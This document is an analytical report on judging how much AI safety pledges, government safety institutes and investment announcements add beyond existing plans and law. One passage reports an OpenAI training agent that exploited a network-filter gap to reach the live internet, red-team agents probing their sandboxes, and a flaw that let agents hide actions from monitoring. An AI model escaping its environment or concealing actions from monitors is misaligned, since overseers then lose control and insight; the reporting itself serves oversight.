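It is hard to know whether the three would have stopped. An analyst can look at how often firms have dropped similar practices, but there are very few cases. Eight of the frameworks in METR's comparison had conditions for halting development. If Anthropic turned out to be the only one of the eight to drop them within a year, the 90 per cent interval for the yearly chance of dropping them would run from under 1 per cent to 47 per cent. With a range that wide, a pledge might change almost nothing or might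 save the practice at nearly half the firms. Direct evidence is better, such as a policy that names the conditions for relaxing a safeguard, or a testing contract that is about to expire.

### When practice improves without a pledge

OpenAI's practice moved the other way in 2026, after a series of accidents. In July its agents were involved in a cyber-attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In August OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models, which is an unusually good measure of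 how thorough the monitoring is.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training, which was meant to access only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the company's network filters and reached the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

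During the pause in training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Several of the changes were meant to last. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November it described its safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now takes place offline, that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that the company can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

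No government ordered these measures. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) quotes President Trump saying that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI attributes its offline training to the escape on 20 September, so the change belongs in the baseline. An analyst who compared OpenAI's controls in August and November could easily credit the White House accord of September 2026 instead, because the accord covers internal controls and OpenAI was one of the six firms in it.

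Promises did play some part. OpenAI had pledged in its Preparedness Framework to apply safeguards during development to any model that reaches the "Critical" level for cyber-attacks, and it slowed down in August partly because its Astra model seemed likely to reach that level. In an assessment of a new government pledge, the framework counts as existing practice, but in an assessment of the Seoul commitments, it would be part of what is being assessed.

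### What the law already requires

A pledge to do what the law already requires adds nothing if the firm would have obeyed the law anyway. The White House signatories intended their commitments to apply only until regulation covered the same issues, and it now covers several of them.

| Rules | In force | Main safety duties on developers |
|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Security assessment and registration for public services that can influence opinion |
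| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | For the most powerful models: testing, risk reduction, cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |

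The EU has also published a code of practice, which firms can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The code is more detailed than the Act. For example, signatories must define levels of risk by what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached.

China has added other rules since 2023, including a requirement from September 2025 to label AI-generated content. Its rules for developers have dealt more with the content models produce for the public than with dangerous capabilities, so a Chinese pledge to test models for biological weapons risks could still add a good deal to the baseline.

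Firms now write documents specifically to satisfy these laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers both the Californian and the European duties, so a promise by OpenAI next year to publish a safety framework would have no additional effect.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish but lets them decide most of its contents. They may also change it if they publish the new version and their reasons. In February 2026, eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic was therefore able to drop its commitment to pause without breaking the law. A pledge to keep conditions for halting development would go beyond the law. So would a pledge to let outsiders test every model before release, because neither California nor New York requires outside evaluations.

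The full duties in SB 53 apply only to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, so a smaller firm that made the same promises might have to change much more. A pledge can also add to a law by taking effect earlier. A developer that had promised in July 2026 to report incidents within 72 hours, and had started at once, would have been about five months ahead of New York's law.

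### What outsiders cannot see

A score of zero from Wang and colleagues means that they did not find sufficient evidence, which a firm may have good reasons to withhold. For example, describing exactly how it guards its model weights could help a thief. The average score of 17 per cent for weight security is therefore a poor estimate of how many firms protect their weights.

One way to account for firms that publish no evidence of weight security is to calculate the baseline twice. Five of the sixteen firms had published some such evidence. The baseline is five firms if the other eleven had no protections and sixteen if they all did. Suppose all sixteen then sign a new pledge and publish convincing evidence. The pledge has added protection at anywhere from zero to eleven firms, though the upper limit is lower in practice because several of the eleven hardly develop models of their own. Its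 effect on disclosure is much clearer. If the eleven would otherwise have published nothing on weight security, the pledge has added disclosure at all of them.

Practices that firms do describe can also be less complete than they sound. OpenAI had monitored its models for some time, but disclosed in August 2026 that it had not monitored every training run in which the models used tools. An inventory compiled that June would probably have recorded the monitoring as complete.

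Outside reviewers can correct such entries. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that the reviewers had not verified this. The right entry is "fixed, according to the company", which an analyst can update if a reviewer confirms the fix.

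If no outside reviewer has examined a firm's practices, the analyst can ask the firm for dated records in confidence. A contract with a testing company, an invoice or the minutes of a release meeting can show when a practice began without revealing how it works. The best time to ask is before the pledge, because afterwards the firm has a reason to present an old practice as new. Even before then, a firm that knows a pledge is coming may not disclose its existing practices, so that it has something to announce.

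## Checking whether a pledged institute or programme was already planned

Governments leave more documents with dates than companies do, so an analyst can often check, without asking anyone, whether a promised institute or programme was already planned. The analyst is looking for relabelled plans, which are projects, budgets or practices that existed before a pledge but that a government presents as a result of it. Relabelling need not be dishonest, since officials who need pledges for a summit statement naturally look first at what their ministries are already doing.

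### Five questions for each promise

A pledge usually bundles several promises, some older than others, so the analyst starts by splitting it. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, on the second day of the Bletchley summit. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers offered a permanent research body, tests of advanced models, priority use of public computing and yearly funding for the rest of the decade. They also said they would seek access to companies' models. The analyst puts the same five questions to each of these promises:

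1. When did the government first announce it?
2. Had the government already budgeted the money?
3. Does the wording repeat an earlier document?
4. Who was already responsible for doing it?
5. Have the scope, size or deadline changed since?

| Question | Where to look | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First announcement | Archived web pages, parliamentary answers, speeches | A dated official document describing the same project | A minister's later recollection |
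| Money | Budget documents, spending bills | An approved line with an amount and years | A share of a larger package, with no figure of its own |
| Wording | Earlier strategies and press releases | Several unusual sentences in common | Stock phrases |
| Responsibility | Legal mandates, tenders, job advertisements | Staff or contractors already doing the work | A broad remit that could cover it |
| Changes | Successive versions of the plan | Different numbers or dates | New adjectives |

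A government can misdate its own first announcement. The British policy paper dates the institute's predecessor, a taskforce, to April 2023, but according to a government press release from that April, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers had announced it a month earlier. Official pages also change. The online version of the policy paper was updated on 17 January 2024, so checking what ministers promised on launch day requires an archived copy.

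Parliamentary records are harder to alter, and they sometimes include the reason for a policy's timing. In a written statement to the UK Parliament on 19 September 2023, the technology secretary said the government would respond to a consultation on AI regulation later that year so that it could take account of the summit. This is good evidence that the summit affected when the response came out.

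Canada has one of the clearest budget records. Its budget of 16 April 2024 proposed C$50 million over five years for a safety institute, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute establishment as part of Budget Bill 2024*. When the institute launched that November, the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) described it as one part of a C$2.4 billion investment. The C$50 million is about 2 per cent of that investment, so an analyst who read only the launch announcement could badly overestimate the institute's funding.

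Staff already doing the work are better evidence of an existing plan than a mandate to do it. The British taskforce's researchers became the institute's first team, and the taskforce's chair and advisory board stayed on. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities* sets out the AI duties that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Those duties covered much of what an AI safety institute would do, but they did not amount to a plan to create one. The case for an existing plan would be stronger if NIST had already been advertising for model testers.

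The functions of Japan's AI Safety Institute changed between announcement and launch. Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* lists accrediting AI companies among the functions the government first had in mind. The institute opened in mid-February, and the provisional duties in *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), a notice from Japan's economy ministry (METI), do not include accreditation. An analyst who checked only whether an institute of that name had opened would have concluded that Japan had carried out the full plan.

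If the money and staff were in place by the freeze date, the pledge is a relabelled plan, and only a change to that plan can count towards the additional effect. For example, if a ministry had budgeted for 40 model testers by 2028 and then pledges 60 by 2027, the additional effect is 20 extra testers, plus having the other 40 a year early. A plan that ministers had announced but not funded counts only as an announced intention, so the central baseline excludes it.

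### Comparing documents by computer

Reading every earlier strategy and press release takes weeks, so analysts can use a program to find repeated wording. A simple program splits each sentence into overlapping three-word sequences and counts how many also appear in an older document.

A letter from Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, to a House of Lords committee contains an example of copied text (Donelan 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). One sentence, about the danger of being caught off guard by AI progress, has 38 three-word runs, and 28 of them (74 per cent) also appear in the matching sentence of the policy paper. Somebody clearly copied the text, but the government issued both documents on 2 November 2023, so this is not relabelling. A program can find such a match, but the analyst still has to establish which text came first and whether it describes an earlier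 plan.

Programs of this kind miss plans that officials have reworded. In June 2023 the taskforce would "carry out research on AI safety", according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. In the November policy paper, the institute would "conduct fundamental research on how to keep people safe". The same team would do this work, yet the two sentences share no run of three words. Names also change, and the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* lists three for the British body in its first year: the Foundation Model Taskforce, the Frontier AI Taskforce and the AI Safety Institute. A search for the third name would miss the plan's first seven months.

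The opposite error is to flag routine phrases. The words "AI Safety Institute" appear in both the Japanese and the American launch announcements, so a text-matching program would count them as a match between two unrelated plans. Abbreviations can cause similar errors, since CAISI has stood for both the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

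Giving rare phrases more weight reduces the number of false matches. A common formula is:

weight = ln(N/n)

Here N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the phrase. In a collection of 200 government documents on AI, a phrase that appears in 100 of them gets a weight of 0.7, and one that appears in only two gets 4.6. The weighting doesn't help with plans that have been reworded. The analyst can look for those by using a language model to compare sentences by meaning, but this will produce more false matches because safety institutes everywhere do similar work.

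A program that compares a pledge with earlier plans needs a threshold for how similar two passages must be before it flags them. Suppose a pledge contains 50 promises, of which 20 are earlier plans relabelled as new. A loose threshold flags 28 promises, including 18 of the 20, so ten flags are false. A strict threshold flags 12, including 11 of the 20, so it misses nine. The loose threshold is better here because a person can rule out ten false flags in a day or two, whereas every missed plan gives the pledge credit it doesn't deserve. Someone should also read a sample of the unflagged promises to estimate how many relabelled plans the program missed.

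### Eight institutes

AI safety institutes are a good test of the procedure because governments created several of them and held three summits within the same two years. The Bletchley declaration of November 2023 called for more public-sector capability but did not mention safety institutes. The Seoul declaration of May 2024 supported existing efforts to create or expand them. It named no country's institute, so the table's fifth column records only whether each government signed the declaration.

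| Place | First announced | Budget line | Launch | Declaration that covers it | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | March 2023 as a taskforce, 26 October 2023 as an institute | £100 million, April 2023 | 2 November 2023 | Seoul | Before Bletchley |
| European Union | June 2023, in the European Parliament's version of the AI Act | Inside the European Commission's budget | 24 January 2024, by a Commission decision | Seoul | Before Bletchley |
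| United States | 1 November 2023 | $10 million for fiscal 2024, approved in March 2024 | First director appointed in February 2024 | Seoul | At Bletchley |
| Japan | 21 December 2023 | No figure in the launch notice; part of an existing agency | 14 February 2024 | Seoul | Seven weeks after Bletchley |
| Canada | 7 April 2024 | C$50 million over five years, 16 April 2024 | November 2024 | Seoul | Six weeks before Seoul |
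| South Korea | 21 May 2024 | Inside a state research institute | 27 November 2024 | Seoul | At Seoul |
| India | 30 January 2025 | Inside the IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024 | In stages from 2025 | None; India did not sign the Seoul declaration | Eleven days before Paris |
| France | 31 January 2025 | Shared among existing bodies | The same day | Seoul | Ten days before Paris |

The American date comes from Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), and the budget line from the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Japan's Cabinet Office (2024) quotes the prime minister's announcement of 21 December. Each plan began no later than its first-announcement date, but an older document showing an earlier start may still turn up.

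The EU's AI Office is mainly a regulator, but it serves as the EU's institute in the international network, as Belfield notes. Membership is weak evidence that a country already has an institute. Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) lists France among the ten members at the network's first meeting in November 2024, two months before France announced its institute. South Korea's institute opened about a week after the meeting.

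Whether an institute counts as already planned depends on which summit the analyst is assessing. Governments announced two of the eight institutes before Bletchley, one during it and five afterwards. For Seoul, the first summit whose declaration mentioned such institutes, the counts are five before, one during and two after. The Canadian institute already had a budget line before Seoul, so crediting it to the Seoul declaration would relabel an existing plan. A government could still argue that Bletchley had prompted Canada to act.

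### When an early date is not enough

A plan that a government announces a few weeks before a summit may exist because of the summit. Britain announced its institute on 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit opened. To account for plans made in anticipation of the summit, the analyst can set the freeze date in early June 2023, when the UK government announced the summit in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. Inquirer Technology's *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) reported the announcement on 8 June.

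With that freeze date, the taskforce and its £100 million belong in the baseline, but its concentration on safety may not. In April the government intended the money for AI infrastructure and public-service procurement, and wanted Britain to have "sovereign" capabilities. Safety was one of several aims. By 18 June, ten days after the Reuters story, the taskforce's key focus for the months before the summit was safety research. The Center for AI Safety wrote that the taskforce's purpose "has always been the same", which is hard to reconcile with the April press release. When the institute opened in November, the ministry kept the work of finding public-sector uses for AI.

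The other British promises were also made at different times. By 18 June, companies had already promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. The promised computing power relied partly on the March 2023 budget, which had put around £900 million into a supercomputer and an AI research resource. The clearest addition in November was the promise to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade. The summit might therefore have led a taskforce that would have existed anyway to focus more on safety and last longer. But alarm about AI was growing quickly that spring and could have caused both the summit and the stronger focus on safety.

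Draft budgets, briefing notes and recruitment plans can help to separate these explanations because they show what officials intended before they knew about the summit. If a note from May 2023 had scheduled the taskforce to become permanent in April 2024, the summit would have brought that forward by five months. If nobody had raised the idea before June, the summit would be a more plausible cause. Analysts can request these documents under freedom of information laws, though ministries often withhold policy advice.

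Interviews are useful mainly for finding out which documents to ask for. An official who helped to run a summit has a reason to credit it with results, and nearly everyone remembers the order of events less well after a year or two. Questions about sequence, such as "What were you working on in May, and who changed it?", are more likely to produce checkable answers than questions about causes, such as "Did the summit create the institute?" Finance officials are worth interviewing because they had to approve the money and usually have less stake in the summit's reputation.

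The third kind of evidence is what happened in similar countries with no role in the summit. If they created similar institutes at about the same time, the summit was probably not essential. Very few countries qualify as comparisons for safety institutes. Canada planned to "follow the U.S. and U.K." (Hemmadi, 2024, *Federal budget to pump $2B into AI compute*), so its institute may be an indirect effect of Bletchley. India did not sign the Seoul declaration, but it co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one.

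Japan's own documents suggest that its AI Safety Institute had more than one cause. The economy ministry attributed the launch to growing international interest in AI safety. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) places its founding after both the Bletchley summit and the Hiroshima process, a separate G7 effort that Japan had led since May 2023. An analyst could reasonably count the summit as only a partial influence on the institute's creation.

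The European Union is the most informative case. The Parliament proposed an AI office while amending a law that the Commission had put forward in 2021, so the EU would probably have created one without any summit. This suggests that large governments had domestic reasons to build some capacity to oversee AI, though they might not all have chosen a safety institute on the British model. Brookings describes the network of institutes as "springing from" Bletchley, which is plausible for the later institutes.

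According to the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the new American institute would support duties from the executive order that Biden had signed earlier the same week, so NIST would have had to do much of the work anyway. The summit may have influenced the institute's name and the date of its announcement, which came while the commerce secretary was attending the summit and less than a week after Britain had announced its own institute. It is less clear whether the $10 million belongs in the baseline, because Congress approved it four months later and might have paid for the same duties without an institute.

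### Pledges that protect an existing plan

A pledge that relabels an existing plan can still have an effect, because a public promise may make a programme harder to cancel. Similarly, a public promise may keep a firm's safety testing going.

Suppose an institute is due to receive £50 million a year for five years, and that without a pledge there is a 20 per cent chance at the start of each year that ministers will close it permanently. Its expected funding is then about £134 million, compared with the planned £250 million. If a pledge cuts the yearly chance of closure to 5 per cent, expected funding rises to about £215 million. The pledge therefore adds about £80 million in expected funding, even though the planned budget is unchanged.

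How much a pledge protects an institute depends on what it commits the government to. Britain promised its institute funding to the end of the decade, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement" for the money, so ministers could have cut the institute without breaking the promise. The institute continued after the government that founded it left office, but the next government may have had its own reasons for keeping it.

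A law is usually harder to undo. In June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte that would write the American centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money each year. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), it had provided up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. If the bill passes, an international pledge to maintain the centre will add less protection.

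An institution can also stay open but become less useful. The American centre survived a change of president, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its annual budget of $10 million was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had also been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An analyst who recorded only whether the centre still existed would miss most of this decline. Staff numbers, completed tests and published reports are better measures of what a pledge has protected.

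A claim that a pledge protected an already planned programme needs evidence that the programme was at risk. The best evidence is a dated proposal to cut the programme, followed by a record of officials citing the pledge when they decided to keep it. If no such record exists, the analyst can look at what happened to similar programmes that no pledge covered. If ministers cut most of those in the same budget but kept the pledged one, the pledge is a reasonable explanation. If they cut none of them, the programme would probably have survived without the pledge.

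## Splitting government investment announcements into new and existing money

Existing plans relabelled as new are harder to spot in an investment total than in a promise to open an institute, because one total can combine dozens of projects with different histories. The analyst has to break the total into parts and work out which could be new.

### The parts of a headline figure

Seven parts cover most of what governments put into these totals. The amounts below are for an invented announcement of $100 billion.

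| Part | What belongs in it | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Public money already budgeted | Grants and loans approved before the freeze date | 10 |
| New public money | Spending approved because of the pledge | 5 |
| Private projects already announced | Sites that a company had named or begun to build | 30 |
| Routine company spending | Wages, supplies and equipment that a firm buys every year | 20 |
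| Trade targets | Goals for imports, exports or purchases | 15 |
| Double entries | Projects that appear twice, or under two companies | 8 |
| Remainder | Whatever is left, which may be new | 12 |

The next step is to discount the remainder by the chance that anyone will spend it:

expected new spending = N + pU

Here N is new public money, U is the remainder and p is the chance that the remainder is spent. If p is 50 per cent, the $100 billion announcement contains $11 billion of expected new spending ($5 billion + $6 billion).

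Each dollar should go into only one part, or the analyst will subtract it twice. The analyst should also convert the amounts to a common period. The White House's *TRUMP EFFECT*, a list of investments last updated in May 2025, includes $1.4 trillion from the United Arab Emirates over ten years and $600 billion from Saudi Arabia over four. That is $140 billion a year from the Emirates and $150 billion a year from Saudi Arabia, even though the Emirati total is more than twice as large.

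Expected new spending can still exceed the pledge's additional effect, because a company may have privately chosen a site before the government made its pledge. Asking the same five questions about dates, budgets and wording that were used for institutes will sometimes reveal this.

### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, President Trump's first full day back in office, the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle joined him at the White House to announce Stargate, a venture that would spend $500 billion on American AI data centres over four years. OpenAI's *Announcing the Stargate Project* said the venture would start deploying $100 billion "immediately" and that construction was already under way.

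The first site was in Abilene, Texas. Its developer, Crusoe, announced a 200-megawatt data centre there in July 2024, with plans to expand to 1.2 gigawatts (Crusoe, 2024). According to Crusoe (2025), construction began in June 2024, seven months before the White House event. OpenAI was going to use the site anyway. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas, data center campus*, the original plan was for Oracle to lease the site and sublease it to Microsoft for OpenAI.

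The overlap with existing projects was public. The construction magazine ENR quotes Oracle's Larry Ellison telling the White House audience that the data centres "are actually under construction". S&P Global (2025) reported that the first $100 billion was said to include projects already announced and under way, such as Abilene.

At Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, the first 200 megawatts would cost up to about $9 billion including chips, and the full 1.2 gigawatts up to about $53 billion. Both figures are somewhat high because cooling uses part of the power. Existing money could therefore make up roughly a tenth to a half of the $100 billion, depending on whether the analyst counts the second phase as existing. Crusoe had published the plan for that phase in 2024 but did not announce the start of building until March 2025.

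A published plan with a named site and a power supply belongs in the central baseline, so the higher figure is better. That could change if loan documents showed that lenders had agreed to finance the second phase only because of Stargate. Sites the partners chose later are more likely to represent new money. In July 2025 the partners were still negotiating with several states about locations, and that autumn five more sites brought the planned investment to over $400 billion.

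### What reporters found in the White House list

Reuters' *Trump boasts of $14 tn US investment, WH lists just $2.6 tn* (2025) reviewed the White House's investment list as of 2 July 2025, which had more than 70 projects worth over $2.6 trillion. About half of this, more than $1.3 trillion, had originated under President Biden or was routine spending.

The most useful evidence came from American states, which compete for factories with grants and tax breaks. These negotiations leave dated records. Since 2022, Lego had been working with Virginia on incentives for its $366 million distribution centre. The yogurt maker Chobani had approached New York about its $1.2 billion plant in May 2024. Corning's $1.5 billion investment in Michigan included $900 million that it had announced in February 2024.

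Hyundai's $5.8 billion steel plant in Louisiana is harder to classify. The company chose the site in December 2024, after Trump had won the election but before he took office, so it might have been anticipating his tariffs. But it had searched the whole country first, and if that search began before the election, Hyundai would probably have built the plant anyway.

The smaller projects that Reuters describes add up to less than $50 billion, so a few very large entries must account for most of the $1.3 trillion. Reuters discusses two such entries, Apple's and Stargate's, at $500 billion each. An analyst who counts only part of either as existing money will get a much lower total for existing money than one who counts all of it.

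By November 2025 the list had grown to $9.6 trillion. CBS News' *Trump touts over $20 trillion in new U.S. investments* found that companies accounted for over $3 trillion and foreign governments for nearly $6 trillion. Micron, which makes memory chips, was listed at $200 billion, but a spokesman confirmed that the company had announced $120 billion of that in 2022. Only $3 billion of GlobalFoundries' $16 billion was new. Both companies' earlier plans had support from the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed. A $3 billion pledge by Kraft Heinz appeared twice on the list.

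Some of the largest entries were not investments. Qatar and the United States had agreed to generate an "economic exchange" of at least $1.2 trillion, more than five times Qatar's yearly output. India's $500 billion was a target for two-way trade by 2030. Bloomberg Law's *Seeing Fact vs Fiction in Trump Investment Claims* (2025) reports that Bloomberg Economics reviewed 137 projects and concluded that about $7 trillion of the $9.6 trillion could count as real investment pledges.

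Double counting can be hard to detect when companies work on the same project. Jacobson and Karmia (2025), in *Trump says the US secured at least $18 trillion worth of investments*, report that AI made up more than 80 per cent of the private companies' investments, and that Bloomberg could not tell how much of the money on the investment list was counted more than once. For example, the chipmaker Nvidia has its own entry for $500 billion of AI infrastructure but is also a technology partner in Stargate. If Stargate buys Nvidia's systems, both entries may include the same dollars. Counting only the final buyer's spending avoids this overlap.

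The analyst should also look for mistakes before adding anything up. A March version of the White House's *President Trump Has Secured Trillions of Dollars in New Investments* (2026) lists an $80 billion factory by the Chinese company Kingsun. The entries are roughly in order of size, and this one sits between $85 million and $75 million, so it should almost certainly be $80 million. Hitachi's $1 billion investment supposedly includes a $457 billion transformer plant. The same version also counts $340 billion that Amazon had already spent the previous year. It lists Kraft Heinz only once, but still has Micron at $200 billion and GlobalFoundries at $16 billion.

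### Measuring Apple's increase over its earlier promises

Apple has made a large American spending promise three times since 2018, which makes it possible to measure each against the one before.

| Promise | Total | Period | Per year | Increase over the previous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | $350 billion | 5 years | $70 billion | No earlier promise |
| April 2021 | $430 billion | 5 years | $86 billion | $16 billion |
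| February 2025 | $500 billion | 4 years | $125 billion | $39 billion |

The annual increase depends on the period as well as the total. Apple (2025) specified four years for the last promise. Gurman (2025), in *Apple will add 20,000 U.S. jobs amid threat from Trump tariffs*, used that period to calculate the $39 billion annual increase and called the promise a slight acceleration. Reuters' July review gave the period as five years, which would make the promise $100 billion a year and the increase only $14 billion.

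Of the $500 billion pledged over four years, $344 billion continues the old rate of $86 billion a year, and the other $156 billion is the increase. The 2021 pledge expired in April 2026 and covered only the first 14 months of the new one, but even without a new pledge, the company would have been very unlikely to stop spending then.

Apple would probably have kept increasing its spending, too. The annual spending it promised rose by about 7 per cent a year between 2018 and 2021. If that growth had continued to 2025, it would have reached roughly $113 billion a year. The new pledge exceeds that by $12 billion a year, or about $50 billion over the whole period. Three analysts told Reuters that the $500 billion was in line with what they would expect from Apple's finances. Reuters' *Apple to invest $500b in US, create 20,000 jobs by 2026* (2025) reports that the company declined to say how much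 it had already planned to spend.

Much of the money is not investment in the usual sense. Apple (2018) gave enough detail to break down its first promise of $350 billion over five years. The company was already spending $55 billion a year with American suppliers and manufacturers, or $275 billion over five years. The other $75 billion included a tax payment of about $38 billion on profits brought home from abroad. That leaves around $37 billion, about a tenth of the total, for buildings, equipment and support for manufacturers, and some of this was presumably routine. Apple (2021) also counted television productions in 20 states.

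### The White House's reply

The White House told Reuters, when asked about projects that predated Trump, that companies had announced their final investment decisions while he was in office. Spokesman Kush Desai called Trump's leadership and policies "a critical catalyst converting hypothetical discussions into firm investment commitments".

It is reasonable to object to putting every old project in the baseline at full value, since many discussions with state officials come to nothing. Suppose ten projects of $1 billion each had a 70 per cent chance of going ahead under the old policies and have a 90 per cent chance under the new ones. Expected investment has risen from $7 billion to $9 billion, so the new policies should be credited with $2 billion rather than with $10 billion or nothing.

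It is hard to find evidence that the chances rose. Desai also pointed out to the BBC that many firms had explicitly credited Trump, but firms that want relief from tariffs have a reason to flatter him. The BBC's *The reality behind Trump's incredible investment claims* quotes Martin Chorzempa, an economist who sees a strong incentive for companies "to provide as large a number as possible". The case for a real effect is stronger in pharmaceuticals, where an analyst at the bank ING thought the threat of tariffs had definitely been a catalyst for plans to manufacture in the United States.

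Policies can also stop projects. A list of announcements leaves these out, but an estimate of the policies' net effect has to subtract the lost investment. Roche warned that Trump's plans for drug prices threatened its promised $50 billion investment. According to CBS News, the research group Atlas Public Policy found that funding cuts and policy changes had halted over $20.8 billion of clean manufacturing investment in 2025.

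### How much of the remainder anyone will spend

The reviews make it possible to break down much of the $9.6 trillion. In the table, Bloomberg's $7 trillion is assumed to still include all the entries below it. For Apple, the table uses the $600 billion the company had reached by August 2025, minus four years of investment at the rate it promised in 2021.

| Step | Billions of dollars removed | Billions left |
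|---|---|---|
| White House list, November 2025 | | 9,600 |
| Trade targets and purchases | 2,600 | 7,000 |
| Older Micron and GlobalFoundries projects | 133 | 6,867 |
| Second Kraft Heinz entry | 3 | 6,864 |
| Apple's earlier rate of spending | 344 | 6,520 |
| Abilene | Up to 53 | About 6,470 |
| Overlap between Nvidia and Stargate | 0 to 500 | About 5,970 to 6,470 |

The remainder is still very large, but more than half of it comes from four pledges: $1.4 trillion from the Emirates, $1 trillion from Japan, and $600 billion each from Saudi Arabia and companies in the European Union. These pledges are also among the vaguest. The European figure is what companies "are expected to invest". Japan's negotiator said that its initial $550 billion would be a mixture of investments, loans and loan guarantees, and a guarantee may never cost anything.

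Past pledges give some idea of how heavily to discount new ones. In 2017 Trump announced that Saudi Arabia would buy $400 billion of American goods, but CBS News reports that exports of goods and services to the country over his first term came to less than a quarter of that. At the same rate, the new Saudi pledge of $600 billion would produce at most $150 billion. This is only one case, and it concerned purchases rather than investment, but it's a better starting point than assuming that the whole sum will arrive.

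Half-built data centres are more likely to go ahead than vague diplomatic promises, so the remainder needs more than one discount. Suppose a remainder of $350 billion contains $50 billion for sites under construction, $100 billion for sites without permits, and $200 billion with no named project. If the chances of the money being spent are 90, 50 and 10 per cent respectively, the expected spending is $45 billion + $50 billion + $20 billion, or $115 billion. The 10 per cent needs the most justification because it applies to the largest group, where a small change in the percentage changes the total most.

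In May 2025, when pledges from companies and countries exceeded $6 trillion, Goldman Sachs economists expected the specific projects to add $30 billion to $135 billion a year to American output (Brown, 2025, *A Multitrillion-Dollar Wave of Investment?*). The BBC explains that the lower figure allows for projects that might fail or would have happened anyway, and excludes those backed by foreign governments. Over four years, the range is $120 billion to $540 billion, or 2 to 9 per cent of the pledges.

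The Goldman economists also found "near zero correlation" between the surge in companies' commitments and analysts' estimates of what those companies would spend. If the commitments had contained much new money, analysts should have expected more spending from the firms that promised the most. But analysts then badly underestimated AI capex in 2026, so Goldman's range may be too low for data centres.

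### Britain's data centres

British announcements raised similar problems on a smaller scale. A Guardian investigation in March 2026 found that the "two new datacentres" of CoreWeave, a chip-rental company, were rented space in existing buildings.

The buildings were therefore not new, but the computing hardware in them, which usually costs more, could be. If CoreWeave filled the space with chips it would otherwise have installed abroad, it could have greatly increased Britain's computing capacity while adding little construction. An analyst should classify the building and the chips separately, using the lease for the building and purchase or customs records for the chips.

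The Guardian also found no contract for the $2.5 billion promised by Nscale, a British data centre company. The company could still spend the money, so the sum belongs in the remainder at a low probability. At 20 per cent, for example, it would count as $500 million.

The government said it was not auditing the commitments. It could add them to a national total when companies made them, but it would have no record of its own of how much they then invested. Ministers could fix this cheaply by including companies in official announcements only if they agree to report each year what they have spent and which projects predated the announcement.

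### France and the European Union

President Macron announced €109 billion in AI investment, and the European Commission announced its €200 billion InvestAI programme, in the week of the Paris summit in February 2025. The two totals need different treatment because the French total was mainly private and foreign money, while the Commission's combined private pledges with public funds.

The largest French item was an Emirati plan to put €30 billion to €50 billion into a data centre campus. The Canadian investment firm Brookfield promised another €20 billion. If the €109 billion total counts the Emirati plan at €50 billion, counting it at €30 billion would reduce the total to €89 billion. Neither investment is French public spending. Both sums start in the remainder, but the analyst might move part of them to existing projects after checking planning files or earlier company statements.

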